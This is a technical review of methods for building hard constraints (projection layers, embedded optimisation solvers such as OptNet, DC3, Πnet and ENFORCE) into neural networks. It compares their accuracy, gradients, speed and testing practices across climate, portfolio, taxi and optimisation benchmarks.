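In the first three tasks, the true outputs satisfy the equations, and KKT-Hardnet's error was 23 to 39 per cent lower than the plain network's. Part of this gain may come from faster learning. In the first task, the plain network's typical error was about 11 on a smooth function of one variable whose values lie between 1 and 69, so it was far from fully trained. KKT-Hardnet's error fell nearly ten times as fast, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

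In the blending task, the network predicts flow rates and a sulphur percentage. Some constraints multiply these outputs together, so the feasible set is not convex. KKT-Hardnet's error was 36 per cent higher than the plain network's, but the experiment doesn't show whether the projection, the training or the data caused the increase.

### When the rule is wrong

Suppose a rule limits an output to at most 10, but the true value is 12. Projection moves any output above 10 to 10, which gives an error of 2. This raises the error if the network's output was 13, which was off by 1, but lowers it if the output was 15, which was off by 3. A false rule can therefore improve accuracy when the network's output is further from the true value than the rule's limit is.

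Let δ be the distance from the true answer to the nearest point in a convex set of permitted outputs. The error after projection is at least δ, because no permitted output is closer to the truth. It is at most δ plus the error before projection, because projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. As a network improves, its error before projection can approach zero, but its error after projection can't fall below δ. A constraint that excludes the true answer therefore adds the most error to the most accurate networks.

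The last task in the table is an extreme case. The true function is y = x² for x between 1 and 2, and the rule requires y ≤ x, which the true function violates everywhere except at x = 1. The best permitted answer is y = x, whose mean squared error over this range is 1.03. KKT-Hardnet's error was 0.986 on a random sample of the range, so the rule accounts for almost all of it. The KKT-Hardnet paper describes the result as comparable to the plain network's, but its error is about 36 times as large.

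False rules probably also explain the distillation result with six equations. The plain network mentioned earlier fitted its data almost perfectly but broke the equations by the same amount on training and validation data. This suggests that the data themselves don't satisfy all six equations, a possibility that the KKT-Hardnet paper raises. The penalised networks support this explanation. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 reduced the violation from 0.205 to 0.003 but increased the error from 0.002 to 0.108, close to KKT-Hardnet's 0.111. Because two very different methods of enforcement led to nearly the same error, most of the lost accuracy seems to come from the equations rather than from how they are enforced.

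### Conservation laws in climate and weather models

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells too large to show individual clouds, so they need a separate estimate of how clouds affect heat, moisture and radiation. In *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (2019), Beucler, Rasp and colleagues trained networks to make this estimate for a simulated planet covered by ocean. The 218 outputs had to obey four conservation laws, covering energy, water and two kinds of radiation. In the version with hard constraints, the network predicted 214 outputs and the laws determined the other four. The team then tested every network in a climate 4°C warmer than the training climate.

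| Network | Error, training climate | Error, warmer climate | Violation, warmer climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 156 | 633 | 300,000 |
| Light penalty | 154 | 471 | 2,000 |
| Heavy penalty | 177 | 496 | 470 |
| Built-in laws | 169 | 567 | almost 0 |

Building in the laws raised the error by 8 per cent in the familiar climate and lowered it by 10 per cent in the warmer one. The network trained with the light penalty did better in both, with an error 26 per cent below the unconstrained network's in the warmer climate, although it still broke the laws. So the constraint helped the networks generalise, but enforcing it exactly didn't add to the benefit. All the networks were much less accurate in the warmer climate.

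The team's follow-up, *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019), used 42 million training samples. The error with built-in laws was within 3 per cent of the best unconstrained network's, but the four outputs calculated from the laws had unusually large errors. For example, if three outputs must add up to 10 and the first two are each 1 too high, the third, calculated by subtraction, will be 2 too low. Giving the four calculated outputs more weight in the loss largely solved the problem.

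The follow-up also warns that obeying conservation laws doesn't guarantee good predictions far outside the training data, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate. A conservation law only requires errors to cancel, so a network that predicts 5 units too much heating at one height and 5 too little at another still conserves energy. Enforcing the laws made the combined heating and moistening term in the energy equation more accurate, but not its individual components or the rainfall predictions.

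In other applications, the rule is only approximately true of the data. In *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling*, Harder, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2022) trained networks to turn coarse weather maps into detailed ones. Each coarse value had to equal the average of the detailed values in its block. One of their layers adds the same amount to every value in a block so that the average matches the coarse value, which gives the nearest permitted output. This replaces the network's error in the average with any error in the coarse value, so the layer helps when the coarse map gives the more accurate average.

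In most of their tests, Harder and colleagues made the coarse maps by averaging detailed ones, so the rule that the detailed values must average to the coarse value was exactly true. Hard constraints improved accuracy on these maps, and the improvement was larger when they trained on 1950–2000 and tested on 2011–2020 than when they split the years at random. They also tested temperature forecasts for Lake George in New York, where the coarse and detailed maps came from separate simulations and the coarse values differed from the true averages by about 0.68. The hard constraint barely changed the error there, which was 0.950 with the constraint and 0.952 without it. The unconstrained network's averages were already within about 0.18 of the coarse values, so enforcing the rule changed them little.

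The penalised network's error on the same forecasts was 1.020, slightly higher than the error from copying each coarse value across its block. However, the penalty had 99 per cent of the weight in the loss, so a lighter penalty might have done better. Harder and colleagues also report that hard constraints can reduce accuracy when the data strongly violate the rule, as in their tests with a Norwegian climate model.

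According to *WIND* (2026), most AI weather models don't enforce conservation laws, partly because their training data don't strictly obey them. The data come from ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. But without these constraints, small gains or losses of mass and energy can build up, because a forecasting network uses each prediction as the input for the next. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 predictions.

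*Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) trained the FuXi weather model on ERA5 with and without a set of corrections after its output layer. The corrections rescale moisture, rainfall and temperature at every step so that the global totals of dry air, water and energy balance. They made forecasts more accurate, especially at longer range. Rainfall forecasts improved the most, because the corrections reduced the model's tendency to predict drizzle. With the corrections, each pass through the data in the main stage of training took about 60 minutes instead of 50. The corrections also set negative amounts of water and rain to zero, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the rainfall improvement came from that step.

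## How projection layers affect training

The proof that projection can't increase the error applies to a network whose raw outputs are fixed. During training, a projection layer changes the gradients, which can change the raw outputs the network learns to produce.

### How a gradient disappears

Suppose a network has two outputs, the rule is y₁ ≤ 1, and the right answer is (0, 0). The raw output is (3, 0), so the projection layer moves it to (1, 0). The loss, measured as squared distance from the right answer, is now 1, and lowering the final y₁ would reduce it. But small changes to the raw y₁ leave the final y₁ at 1, which is the gradient saturation described earlier.

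The Jacobian is a table of how much each final output changes per unit of change in each raw output. At this point it is:

| | Raw y₁ | Raw y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Final y₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Final y₂ | 0 | 1 |

Training multiplies the gradient at the final output by this table to get the gradient at the raw output. Here the gradient at the final output is (2, 0), so the gradient at the raw output is (0, 0), and this example does nothing to correct the network. Without the layer, the gradient would have been (6, 0), and the next step would have lowered y₁. If the right answer were (0, 2), the gradient would be (2, −4) at the final output and (0, −4) at the raw output. Training would then correct y₂ but leave y₁ at the limit.

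Reinforcement learning researchers call this many-to-one mapping action aliasing. Saturation does no harm if the right answer is on or beyond the limit, because the final y₁ is then the best allowed value.

When an output reaches several limits at once, more of the gradient disappears. Suppose a network divides a portfolio among 11 funds, with at most 25 per cent in each. If its four highest raw outputs each exceed all of the other seven by more than 0.25, the nearest permitted portfolio has 25 per cent in each of those four funds and nothing in the rest. Slightly changing any raw output doesn't change this portfolio, so every entry in the Jacobian is zero.

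### Stability and lost signal

Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks*, use a general formula for this table, which they call the HS-Jacobian. For linear constraints, it is

J = I − H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and each column of H holds the coefficients of a constraint that the final output meets exactly. (If some of these constraints are redundant, H leaves them out.) In the example, H is the single column (1, 0), and the formula gives the table above. Multiplying a gradient by J removes the part that lies along the columns of H and leaves the rest unchanged.

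Two apparently opposite claims about projection follow from this formula. One is that projection makes training more stable because it never amplifies differences between outputs. J multiplies every direction by 1 or 0, so a gradient can't grow as it passes back through the layer. Schneider and Kuhn make the other claim, that projection deprives training of signal. The directions that J multiplies by 0 may include the one in which the network needs to move.

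The stability argument applies only to layers that move the output to the nearest permitted point. In the earlier HardNet-Aff example with nearly parallel limits, raising the raw y₂ by 0.1 raises the final y₁ by 1.

A constraint can also stabilise training for reasons unrelated to the layer's Jacobian. In hyper-connections, a network design, learned weights mix several parallel paths. Large language models with this design were unstable in training until researchers required the mixing weights to be non-negative, with every row and column of the weight matrix adding up to 1. DeepSeek V4 uses this constrained version. Yang and colleagues consider the constraint the main source of stability. Weights that satisfy it average the paths, so repeated mixing can't make the signals grow.

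The usual way to enforce this rule is the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns in turn and satisfies the rule only approximately. Yang and colleagues replaced it with exact projection in an image classifier. Accuracy improved slightly, and peak memory use fell by 11 per cent, from 72,246 to 64,190 megabytes, because training no longer had to store the result of each rescaling.

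They also prove that training with the HS-Jacobian and the Adam optimiser converges under standard assumptions, even though the projection has no ordinary derivative at points such as y₁ = 1. The proof guarantees convergence only to critical points, where the gradient used in training is zero. A network stuck at the raw output (3, 0) is at such a point, so the proof doesn't rule out saturation.

### HardNet's zero gradients

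Min and Azizan describe two cases in which their own layer gives a zero gradient. In the first, there are as many constraints as outputs and the raw output violates all of them, which makes the whole Jacobian zero. In the second, which includes the first, the loss could be reduced only by moving along the coefficients of violated constraints, as in the example above.

In one demonstration, a small network's second output may be at most 0.9. For one training example, the right answer is (−0.5, 0.5), but the network starts above the limit. With a step size of 0.01, training on this example alone stops at a point where the gradient is zero and the answer is still wrong. Adding a second example solves the problem because both examples share the same weights, so the second one's gradient also changes the output for the first. A step size of 0.1 works even with one example.

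Min and Azizan conclude that zero gradients rarely matter in practice, because networks normally train on batches of many examples. This is plausible when only some examples violate the constraints, but less so when most of a batch is stuck at the same limit, a case their demonstration doesn't test.

Their remedy is a warm start. For the first few passes through the data, they switch the layer off and penalise violations, so that the raw outputs are mostly within the limits when the layer is switched on. They used 100 such passes for the optimisation problem with 100 variables, where HardNet-Aff came close to the conventional solver. That result therefore depended on soft penalties as well as the layer.

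### Soft-Radial Projection

Schneider and Kuhn designed Soft-Radial Projection so that different raw outputs always give different final outputs. It works on convex feasible sets and has three steps:

1. Choose a fixed point strictly inside the feasible set, called the anchor.
2. Draw a straight line from the anchor to the raw output. If the line leaves the feasible set, take the point where it crosses the boundary. Otherwise, take the raw output itself.
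3. Move that point back towards the anchor by multiplying its distance from the anchor by a factor r. This factor is always below 1 and approaches 1 as the raw output moves away from the anchor.

RAYEN, the older layer, is similar but omits the third step. It therefore maps all raw outputs beyond the boundary on one line to the same final output, but it loses only the gradient along that line. In the portfolio example, its output still changes with the relative sizes of the raw outputs, whereas nearest-point projection can lose the entire gradient.

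One formula Schneider and Kuhn use is r = ε + (1 − ε)d²/(d² + λ), where d is the distance from the anchor to the raw output. The table applies it to the rule y₁ ≤ 1, with the anchor at (0, 0), ε = 0.05, λ = 1 and the raw y₂ fixed at 0. The slope is the change in the final y₁ per unit change in the raw y₁.

| Raw y₁ | Final y₁, nearest point | Slope | Final y₁, Soft-Radial | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
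| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.0019 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.00007 |

At the raw output (3, 0), the gradient is now about (0.1, 0), so training can lower y₁. But this gradient is nearly 60 times smaller than it would be without a layer, and it shrinks quickly as the raw output moves further away. Schneider and Kuhn prove that their layer's Jacobian, wherever it exists, doesn't completely block any direction, but they acknowledge that the signal fades with distance.

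The layer also limits accuracy when the best permitted output is on the boundary, because its outputs can approach the boundary but never reach it. A final y₁ of 0.999 needs a raw y₁ of about 31, and no finite raw output gives exactly 1.

Schneider and Kuhn measured this effect on 1,024 optimisation problems whose best solutions were on the boundary. Soft-Radial Projection missed 6.4 per cent of the possible improvement over the anchor, while RAYEN missed 5.3 per cent. They also tested a modified hard layer that kept the same distance from the boundary as Soft-Radial Projection but still mapped many raw outputs to the same final output. When they allowed large raw outputs, the modified layer missed 5.5 per cent and Soft-Radial Projection missed 6.5 per cent. Avoiding the many-to-one mapping therefore didn't improve the results on these problems.

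Another test moved the best solutions progressively closer to the boundary. If saturation were the main problem, nearest-point projection should have done better when the solutions were further inside the boundary. But its gap to the optimum was 7 per cent at every distance, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for Soft-Radial Projection and 3 per cent for RAYEN. The ray-based layers were clearly better, but the test doesn't show that saturation was the reason.

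### Portfolios and taxis

Schneider and Kuhn ran their main tests on investment and taxi dispatch. The investment networks chose portfolios with a limit on each holding. They trained on market data from 2010 to 2018 and were tested on data from 2021 to 2025. Their score was the Sharpe ratio after trading costs, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. The taxi network distributed vehicles among 150 zones of New York, with a limit on each zone's share of the fleet. Its score was the share of demand served.

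The table gives averages over five training runs. The investment networks used an LSTM, an older design for sequences, except in the Transformer column. The networks in the last row had no limits on individual holdings or zones.

| Layer | 11 funds | 11 funds, Transformer | 50 stocks | 11 US sectors | Taxis, 10% limit | Taxis, 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
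| DC3 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| HardNet | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| RAYEN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Soft-Radial | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| No individual limits | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With 11 funds, Soft-Radial Projection reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for nearest-point projection. It even beat the network without individual limits. The differences were much smaller in some other tests, such as the US sectors, where all five layers scored between 0.81 and 0.83. With a Transformer, RAYEN fell from second place to last on the 11 funds, but the scores varied too much between runs for this ranking to be reliable.

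Better gradients may not explain all of Soft-Radial Projection's lead. In the fund test, the layer pulled every output towards its anchor, a portfolio with equal amounts in every fund. This made portfolios more diversified and may have reduced trading. The network with this layer replaced an average of 4 per cent of its portfolio at each step, compared with 16 per cent for nearest-point projection. A comparison with a fixed equal-weight portfolio would help show how much the pull contributed.

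The taxi test gives clearer evidence that the method of enforcing a limit can reduce performance. With the 10 per cent limit, four of the layers each served 84 per cent of demand, the same as the network without the limit. The limit itself therefore caused no measurable loss, and nearest-point projection's 12-point shortfall came from how it enforced the limit. With the 2 per cent limit, the same four layers each served 69 per cent. If that is close to the best possible result, the limit caused a loss of about 15 points and nearest-point projection caused a further loss of 5.

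Schneider and Kuhn attribute the shortfall to lost gradients. But RAYEN also maps many raw outputs to the same final output, and it matched the new layer in both taxi tests. The shortfall may depend more on how many gradient directions a layer blocks than on whether it blocks any.

### Learned slack variables

*DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) adds an output for each constraint instead of changing the shape of the projection. It replaces each inequality g ≤ 0 with the equation g + s² = 0, where s is a slack variable. Since s² can't be negative, any solution of the equation also satisfies the inequality. For the rule y₁ ≤ 1, the equation is y₁ = 1 − s².

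The network predicts s along with its ordinary outputs, and the projection layer adjusts all of them until the equations hold. If s is 0.5, for example, y₁ must be 0.75, and a small increase in s lowers y₁. Training can therefore move the output away from the limit by changing s. This doesn't work if s is exactly zero, because a small change in s then has almost no effect on s².

Good predictions of s also prevent unnecessary corrections. An output of y₁ = 0 already obeys the rule, but it satisfies the equation only if s is 1 or −1. If s started at 0, the projection would change an acceptable output. Wang and colleagues therefore first train s to match the actual margins while penalising violations, then switch on the projection. This is similar to HardNet's warm start, but it also helps the projection, which may not converge if it starts too far from a solution.

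In tests on path planning for vehicles, with 200 nonlinear constraints on collisions, curvature and the spacing of points along the path, the method produced successful plans more often than the other learned methods, and a real vehicle could follow its paths. The guarantee is weaker than RAYEN's, because the projection stops after a fixed number of steps even if it hasn't satisfied all the constraints.

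### Training without a gradient through the projection

Aebersold and colleagues avoid saturation by not passing gradients through the projection. Their projection-adaptive loss is the sum of the task loss of the raw output, a penalty for each constraint the raw output violates, and a penalty for the distance a single projection step moves it. In the first example, the raw output (3, 0) would receive the full task gradient of (6, 0), and both penalties would also push y₁ down.

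A constraint's penalty weight rises if the constraint is still violated by more than a set tolerance after the projection step, and falls otherwise. Training therefore concentrates on the violations that are hardest for projection to repair. In use, the system takes up to ten projection steps, so the network's output only has to be close enough for those steps to correct it.

On six artificial problems with a best possible score of 0, this method averaged 0.01, while an augmented Lagrangian network that used the same repair procedure only after training averaged 3.32. Almost all of the difference came from one problem, on which repair after training scored 19.47. On the other five, it scored between 0 and 0.27. Repairing a network after training therefore often works well but can fail badly.

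ENFORCE, which passes gradients through several projection steps, did about as well as projection-adaptive loss on the five problems it could handle. Accounting for the repair during training seems to matter more than differentiating through it. This agrees with the tests by Grontas and colleagues and by Schneider and Kuhn described earlier, in which any harm from saturation was smaller than the harm from leaving the layer out of training.

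The main advantage of projection-adaptive loss is that it needs less time and memory. On the power-grid problem described earlier, DC3 took 9 hours 52 minutes to train, about 2.5 times as long as projection-adaptive loss, and its worst violations were larger. On the aircraft problem, ENFORCE ran out of memory even with one example at a time, while projection-adaptive loss needed 4.4 gigabytes.

### Developers testing their own layers

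Most of these comparisons come from the developers of one of the methods compared, and the rankings differ between papers. In Min and Azizan's tests, HardNet-Aff had the best results of the networks that met every constraint. In Schneider and Kuhn's test with 11 funds, their own layer did much better than HardNet, scoring 0.70 against 0.46.

However, the two papers tested different layers. HardNet-Aff's formula works only when there are no more constrained sums than outputs. The portfolio rules exceed that limit because each fund has its own limits and the total must also be 100 per cent. Schneider and Kuhn therefore used an approximate correction during training and added an exact projection only when they evaluated the network. This is the same mismatch between training and use that hurt the networks with repair added afterwards. For such cases, Min and Azizan offer HardNet-Cvx, which uses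 a solver to find the nearest permitted point, so its results should resemble those of nearest-point projection.

Schneider and Kuhn also tuned the layers unequally, trying 15 combinations of settings for Soft-Radial Projection but no layer-specific settings for RAYEN or nearest-point projection. They properly chose the settings on validation data rather than the test period, but trying more settings still gave the new layer a better chance of suiting the task.

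A method's ranking also depends on its competitors. Nearest-point projection came fourth out of five in the test with 11 funds. When Yang and colleagues used it with their HS-Jacobian to build portfolios from 493 stocks, its only competitor was LinSATNet, an iterative method, which it beat on both Sharpe ratio and training time. Schneider and Kuhn later extended their 11-fund test to include GLinSAT, a version of LinSATNet for general linear constraints. GLinSAT scored 0.68, almost as high as Soft-Radial Projection, but took 30 minutes to train instead of 15 seconds.

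## Optimisation solvers built into networks

A projection layer finds the permitted output nearest to a raw output, which is one kind of optimisation problem. An embedded optimiser can solve other kinds too. The network's earlier layers produce the numbers that define a problem, such as prices or demands, and the last layer outputs its solution. If the problem includes the rule as a constraint, every correct solution obeys it.

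### OptNet and the KKT conditions

Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter introduced the first widely used layer of this kind, OptNet, in 2017. It solves quadratic programs, in which the function to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear. Katyal (2024), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures*, gives the layer's output as the z that minimises

½zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h

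The earlier layers can supply any of Q, q, A, b, G and h. Training those layers requires calculating how the solution changes with these values. OptNet calculates this from the KKT conditions, which hold at a constrained minimum.

Suppose a network controls a battery. The earlier layers predict the demand p and the most the battery can deliver, h. The last layer outputs the z that minimises ½(z − p)² subject to z ≤ h. With a multiplier λ for the limit, the KKT conditions are:

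- z − p + λ = 0
- λ(z − h) = 0
- λ ≥ 0 and z ≤ h

The second condition means that either λ is zero or the output is at the limit. If p = 3 and h = 1, setting λ to zero would give z = 3, which is over the limit. So z = 1, and the first condition gives λ = 2.

For the backward pass, OptNet differentiates the two equations. Small changes dp and dh in the inputs cause changes dz and dλ that satisfy

- dz + dλ = dp
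- λ·dz + (z − h)·dλ = λ·dh

Here λ = 2 and z − h = 0, so the second equation gives dz = dh. A small increase in h raises the output by the same amount, while a small change in p has no effect. If the right output is 2 and the loss is (z − 2)², the gradient is −2 with respect to h and 0 with respect to p, so the next training step raises h.

The zero gradient for p is the gradient saturation described earlier. The gradient for h is nonzero, so the layer can also learn its own constraints. Amos and Kolter used this to learn the rules of a small Sudoku from examples. But if h is a safety limit, training has just raised it to lower the loss. The output still satisfies z ≤ h, but only for the h that the network predicts. To make a safety rule a hard constraint, engineers have to hold constant the part of the problem that expresses it.

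In larger problems, the two equations become a linear system with one unknown for each variable and each constraint. The solver has already factorised this system's matrix in the forward pass, so the backward pass can reuse the result with little extra computation. The factorisation itself is slow because its running time grows with the cube of the problem's size, so doubling the size makes it take about eight times as long.

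### General convex layers and alternating differentiation

In 2019, Akshay Agrawal and colleagues extended the approach to a much wider range of convex problems with software called CvxpyLayers. The software rewrites each problem as a cone program, which has a linear objective and requires some of the variables to lie in a convex cone (a convex set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points). An iterative method then finds the gradients by repeated matrix multiplication, without storing or inverting the full matrix. Katyal reports that this method works for cone programs with millions of variables.

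Alternating differentiation, or Alt-Diff, makes the matrix smaller. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Alternating Differentiation for Optimization Layers*, replace each inequality with an equation that contains a non-negative slack variable, then repeat three updates:

1. Minimise the objective plus multiplier and penalty terms for the constraints, as in the augmented Lagrangian method.
2. Recalculate the slack variables, replacing any negative value with zero.
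3. Adjust the multipliers according to the remaining violations.

After each update, the software also updates the derivatives, so the solution and its gradient are ready at the same time. The largest matrix has one row for each variable, rather than one for each variable plus one for each constraint.

Sun and colleagues timed the three methods on a problem with 3,000 variables and 1,500 constraints. The tolerance sets how accurate the solution must be before the solver stops.

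| Tolerance | OptNet | CvxpyLayers | Alt-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 s | 212 s | 1.2 s |
| 0.001 | 9.5 s | 213 s | 5.8 s |
| 0.00001 | 10.1 s | 213 s | 10.8 s |

Alt-Diff's speed advantage over OptNet depends on stopping early, and at the tightest tolerance OptNet was slightly faster. Sun and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the error in the solution. When they trained a network to schedule power generation, stopping early made almost no difference to the loss. However, stopping early weakens the hard constraint, because the first update in each iteration penalises violations rather than ruling them out, and they disappear fully only as the method converges.

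The ranking also depends on the type of problem. This one was dense, meaning most of the numbers in its matrices were not zero. On problems whose matrices were mostly zeros, CvxpyLayers was faster than OptNet.

### Πnet

Grontas and colleagues made Πnet faster by restricting it to projection onto convex sets. For the earlier factory rule, 3y₁ + 4y₂ ≤ 10, Πnet would add a variable w and split the rule into w = 3y₁ + 4y₂ and w ≤ 10. Each part has a simple formula for the nearest point that satisfies it. The layer alternates between the two formulas, and a correction after each cycle makes the results converge to the nearest point that satisfies both parts.

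Once the method has converged, another cycle would not change the result. Πnet differentiates the equation for this condition, so it doesn't have to store every cycle and backpropagate through it. In practice, it stops after a fixed number of cycles. The output then satisfies any equality constraints exactly but inequalities only approximately, and more cycles bring it closer to satisfying them.

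Grontas and colleagues compared Πnet with CvxpyLayers on the non-convex 100-variable problems described earlier. After 25 passes through the data, both networks were about 0.35 per cent from the optimum, with almost no violation. On an ordinary processor, the only kind CvxpyLayers runs on, training took about 10 minutes with CvxpyLayers and 28 seconds with Πnet. Πnet took 4 seconds on a graphics processor. The rule and the accuracy were the same, so the extra time with CvxpyLayers came entirely from enforcing the rule.

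They also tested problems ten times as large, with 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints. The table gives median solution times, including those for JAXopt, a general solver that runs on graphics processors.

| Method | One problem | 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | 10.2 s | 10,720 s |
| JAXopt layer | 0.058 s | 19.4 s |
| Πnet | 0.0063 s | 0.28 s |
| DC3 | 0.0016 s | 0.025 s |

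The network with the JAXopt layer took about 14 hours to train. DC3 was the fastest once trained, but Grontas and colleagues judged its constraint violations and its distance from the optimum too large for any practical application. They counted a solution as optimal if it was within 5 per cent of the best objective value and violated no constraint by more than 0.001. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of problems.

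Much of Πnet's speed comes from careful numerical work. Its software rescales the constraints before training so that none has much larger coefficients than the others. Without this step, the automatically tuned layer used 350 cycles instead of 50 and took 1.89 seconds instead of 0.28 to solve the 1,024 problems.

A learned solver isn't always faster than a conventional one. On convex problems with 100 variables, a conventional solver that reused its earlier calculations took 0.0006 seconds per problem, about a ninth of Πnet's time. Πnet was faster only on batches and on larger problems.

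Πnet also can't enforce non-convex rules, which include some important safety rules, such as collision avoidance. This rule is non-convex because the average of two safe routes, one passing an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, can go through the obstacle. Grontas and colleagues used Πnet to plan routes for up to 15 vehicles, with limits on position, speed and acceleration, but left collision avoidance to future work.

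### DC3

DC3, which Priya Donti, David Rolnick and Zico Kolter introduced in 2021, handles equality and inequality constraints separately. In the completion step, the network predicts some of the outputs and the equalities determine the rest, as in the climate networks described earlier. In the correction step, DC3 uses gradient descent to reduce any violations of the inequalities while keeping the equalities satisfied.

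Suppose y₁ + y₂ must equal 10 and y₂ may be at most 4. If the network predicts y₁ = 2, completion gives y₂ = 8, which is 4 over the limit. In terms of y₁, the squared violation is (6 − y₁)². With a step size of 0.1, each correction step removes 20 per cent of the remaining violation, so y₂ is still 0.43 over the limit after ten steps, the default in DC3. A step size of 0.5 would fix this violation in one step, but one above 1 would make it grow. With many inequalities, a step size that suits one may be too small or too large for another.

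In tests by Grontas and colleagues, DC3's training diverged on the large problems until they reduced the correction step size to 10⁻⁸. On the small problems, taking 50 correction steps made DC3 slower than Πnet, at 0.0080 seconds per problem compared with 0.0056.

Completion can also fail. Min and Azizan give the example x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1, where x is the input. If the network predicts y₂, the equation can't be solved for y₁ at x = 0, because y₁ is multiplied by zero. If the network predicts y₁ instead, the equation can't be solved for y₂ at x = 1.

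Even when DC3 satisfies every constraint, its solutions can be poor. Min and Azizan included it in the optimisation test described at the start, where HardNet-Aff came within 0.18 of the conventional solver's −14.28. The networks trained on 10,000 problems without solutions, using the objective as the loss. DC3 reached −12.57, so by the same rule enforcement worsened its result by 1.71. It also did worse than the penalised network, which reached −13.13 with small constraint violations. DC3 took about 3,607 seconds to train, compared with 1,344 for HardNet-Aff.

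Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025), in *ENFORCE*, found an even larger gap on problems with 200 variables and 150 linear equalities. The optimum was −10.64, their method reached −10.59 and DC3 reached −6.27. These problems had no inequalities, so the correction step can't explain DC3's result. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann attribute it to completion, which they consider less stable than projection. All three groups compared DC3 with their own methods, but because they agree, one poorly tuned comparison is unlikely to explain the gap.

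### ENFORCE and nonlinear rules

Lastrucci and Schweidtmann's ENFORCE extends projection to nonlinear constraints. It replaces each constraint with a linear approximation at the current output, projects the output onto these approximations, and repeats until the violation is below a set tolerance.

In the earlier wind-direction example, the output had to lie on a circle of radius 1, so y₁² + y₂² = 1. If the raw output is (2, 0), the left-hand side is 3 too high and initially falls at a rate of 4 per unit decrease in y₁. The first projection therefore subtracts 3/4 from y₁, which gives (1.25, 0). The next two give (1.025, 0) and (1.0003, 0).

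This works well only if the raw output is close enough to the permitted set. From (0.1, 0), the first projection goes to (5.05, 0), which is much further from the circle. At (0, 0), the slope is zero, so the projection cannot be calculated. ENFORCE's guarantee is therefore local. During training, it switches the projection on only when this improves the prediction, and it penalises large corrections to keep the raw outputs close to the permitted set.

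ENFORCE was also more accurate than an unconstrained network when fitting a curve from 100 data points, with an average error of 0.06 per cent compared with 0.34 per cent. The projection added 6 milliseconds for 1,000 predictions. This extra time doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it could be negligible for a large model.

On problems with 200 variables and 150 nonlinear equalities, ENFORCE came within 6 per cent of the conventional solver's objective and was about 25 times as fast. Training it took 69 minutes, compared with 11 for an unconstrained network. A network trained with a penalty for violations failed, with a worst violation of 79 and an objective of about 60,000, compared with −29 for the solver.

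Lastrucci and Schweidtmann also repeated two tests from the KKT-Hardnet paper. In the original test on blending streams that contain sulphur, KKT-Hardnet's error was 36 per cent higher than the plain network's. In the repeat it was 16 per cent lower (54 compared with 64), and ENFORCE's error was 61. The original result is therefore weak evidence that projection onto a non-convex set reduces accuracy.

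In their distillation test, the mean squared error was 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ for the plain network, 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for ENFORCE and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for KKT-Hardnet. The ENFORCE paper reports its own error as the lowest, but it is the lowest only among the constrained networks. The plain network broke the equations by at most 0.003, compared with about 0.24 in the version with six equations described earlier. This suggests the data nearly satisfied the equations this time, which would explain why enforcing them added so little error. KKT-Hardnet's error was about 900 times ENFORCE's under the same equations, so almost all of its added error came from the method.

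### When the solver has no answer

If the earlier layers supply the constraints, they can produce a problem that has no solution. For example, they might output the equations y₁ + y₂ = 1 and y₁ + 1.001y₂ = 1.01, whose solution is (−9, 10). Changing 1.01 to 1.02 moves the solution to (−19, 20), and changing 1.001 to 1 makes the equations contradict each other.

The condition number measures how close a matrix is to this kind of failure. It is the ratio of the most to the least the matrix can stretch a vector, about 4,000 here. A singular matrix, which maps some nonzero vectors to zero, has an infinite condition number. Computers work with limited precision, so a solver can fail even when the matrix is only nearly singular.

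Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond NaN*, showed that an attacker can cause these failures. They used gradient descent to search for inputs that made the network produce a singular matrix, which made the solver return "not a number" instead of an answer. One of their networks solved Sudoku puzzles from images, and another set a car's speed from a picture of a traffic sign. In every test, their best attack succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of cases. They argue that a fixed fallback action would not make such a car safe, because the safest response depends on the traffic around it. Solvers that filter a robot's actions can also have no valid answer to return.

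Their remedy limits the condition number to a chosen value B. Before the solver runs, an extra layer finds the directions in which the matrix stretches vectors least and increases the stretching to at least 1/B of the maximum. None of the attacks worked against networks with this layer at any of the four values of B tested.

But in the cases where the solver would be unreliable, it then works on altered constraints, so its output no longer satisfies the original ones exactly. With B = 100, the layer in the example above would output about (0.26, 0.74), which is more reasonable than (−9, 10) but violates each of the original equations by about 0.005.

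The effect on accuracy was mixed. In the Sudoku test, the share of correct cells rose from 91 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent, although results varied widely between runs. In the driving test, the average loss fell from 7,929 to 6.6 with B = 2, because the unprotected network sometimes failed badly even without an attack. On artificial data with a square matrix, the loss was 4.4 without protection, 11.5 with B = 10 and 3.9 with B = 200.

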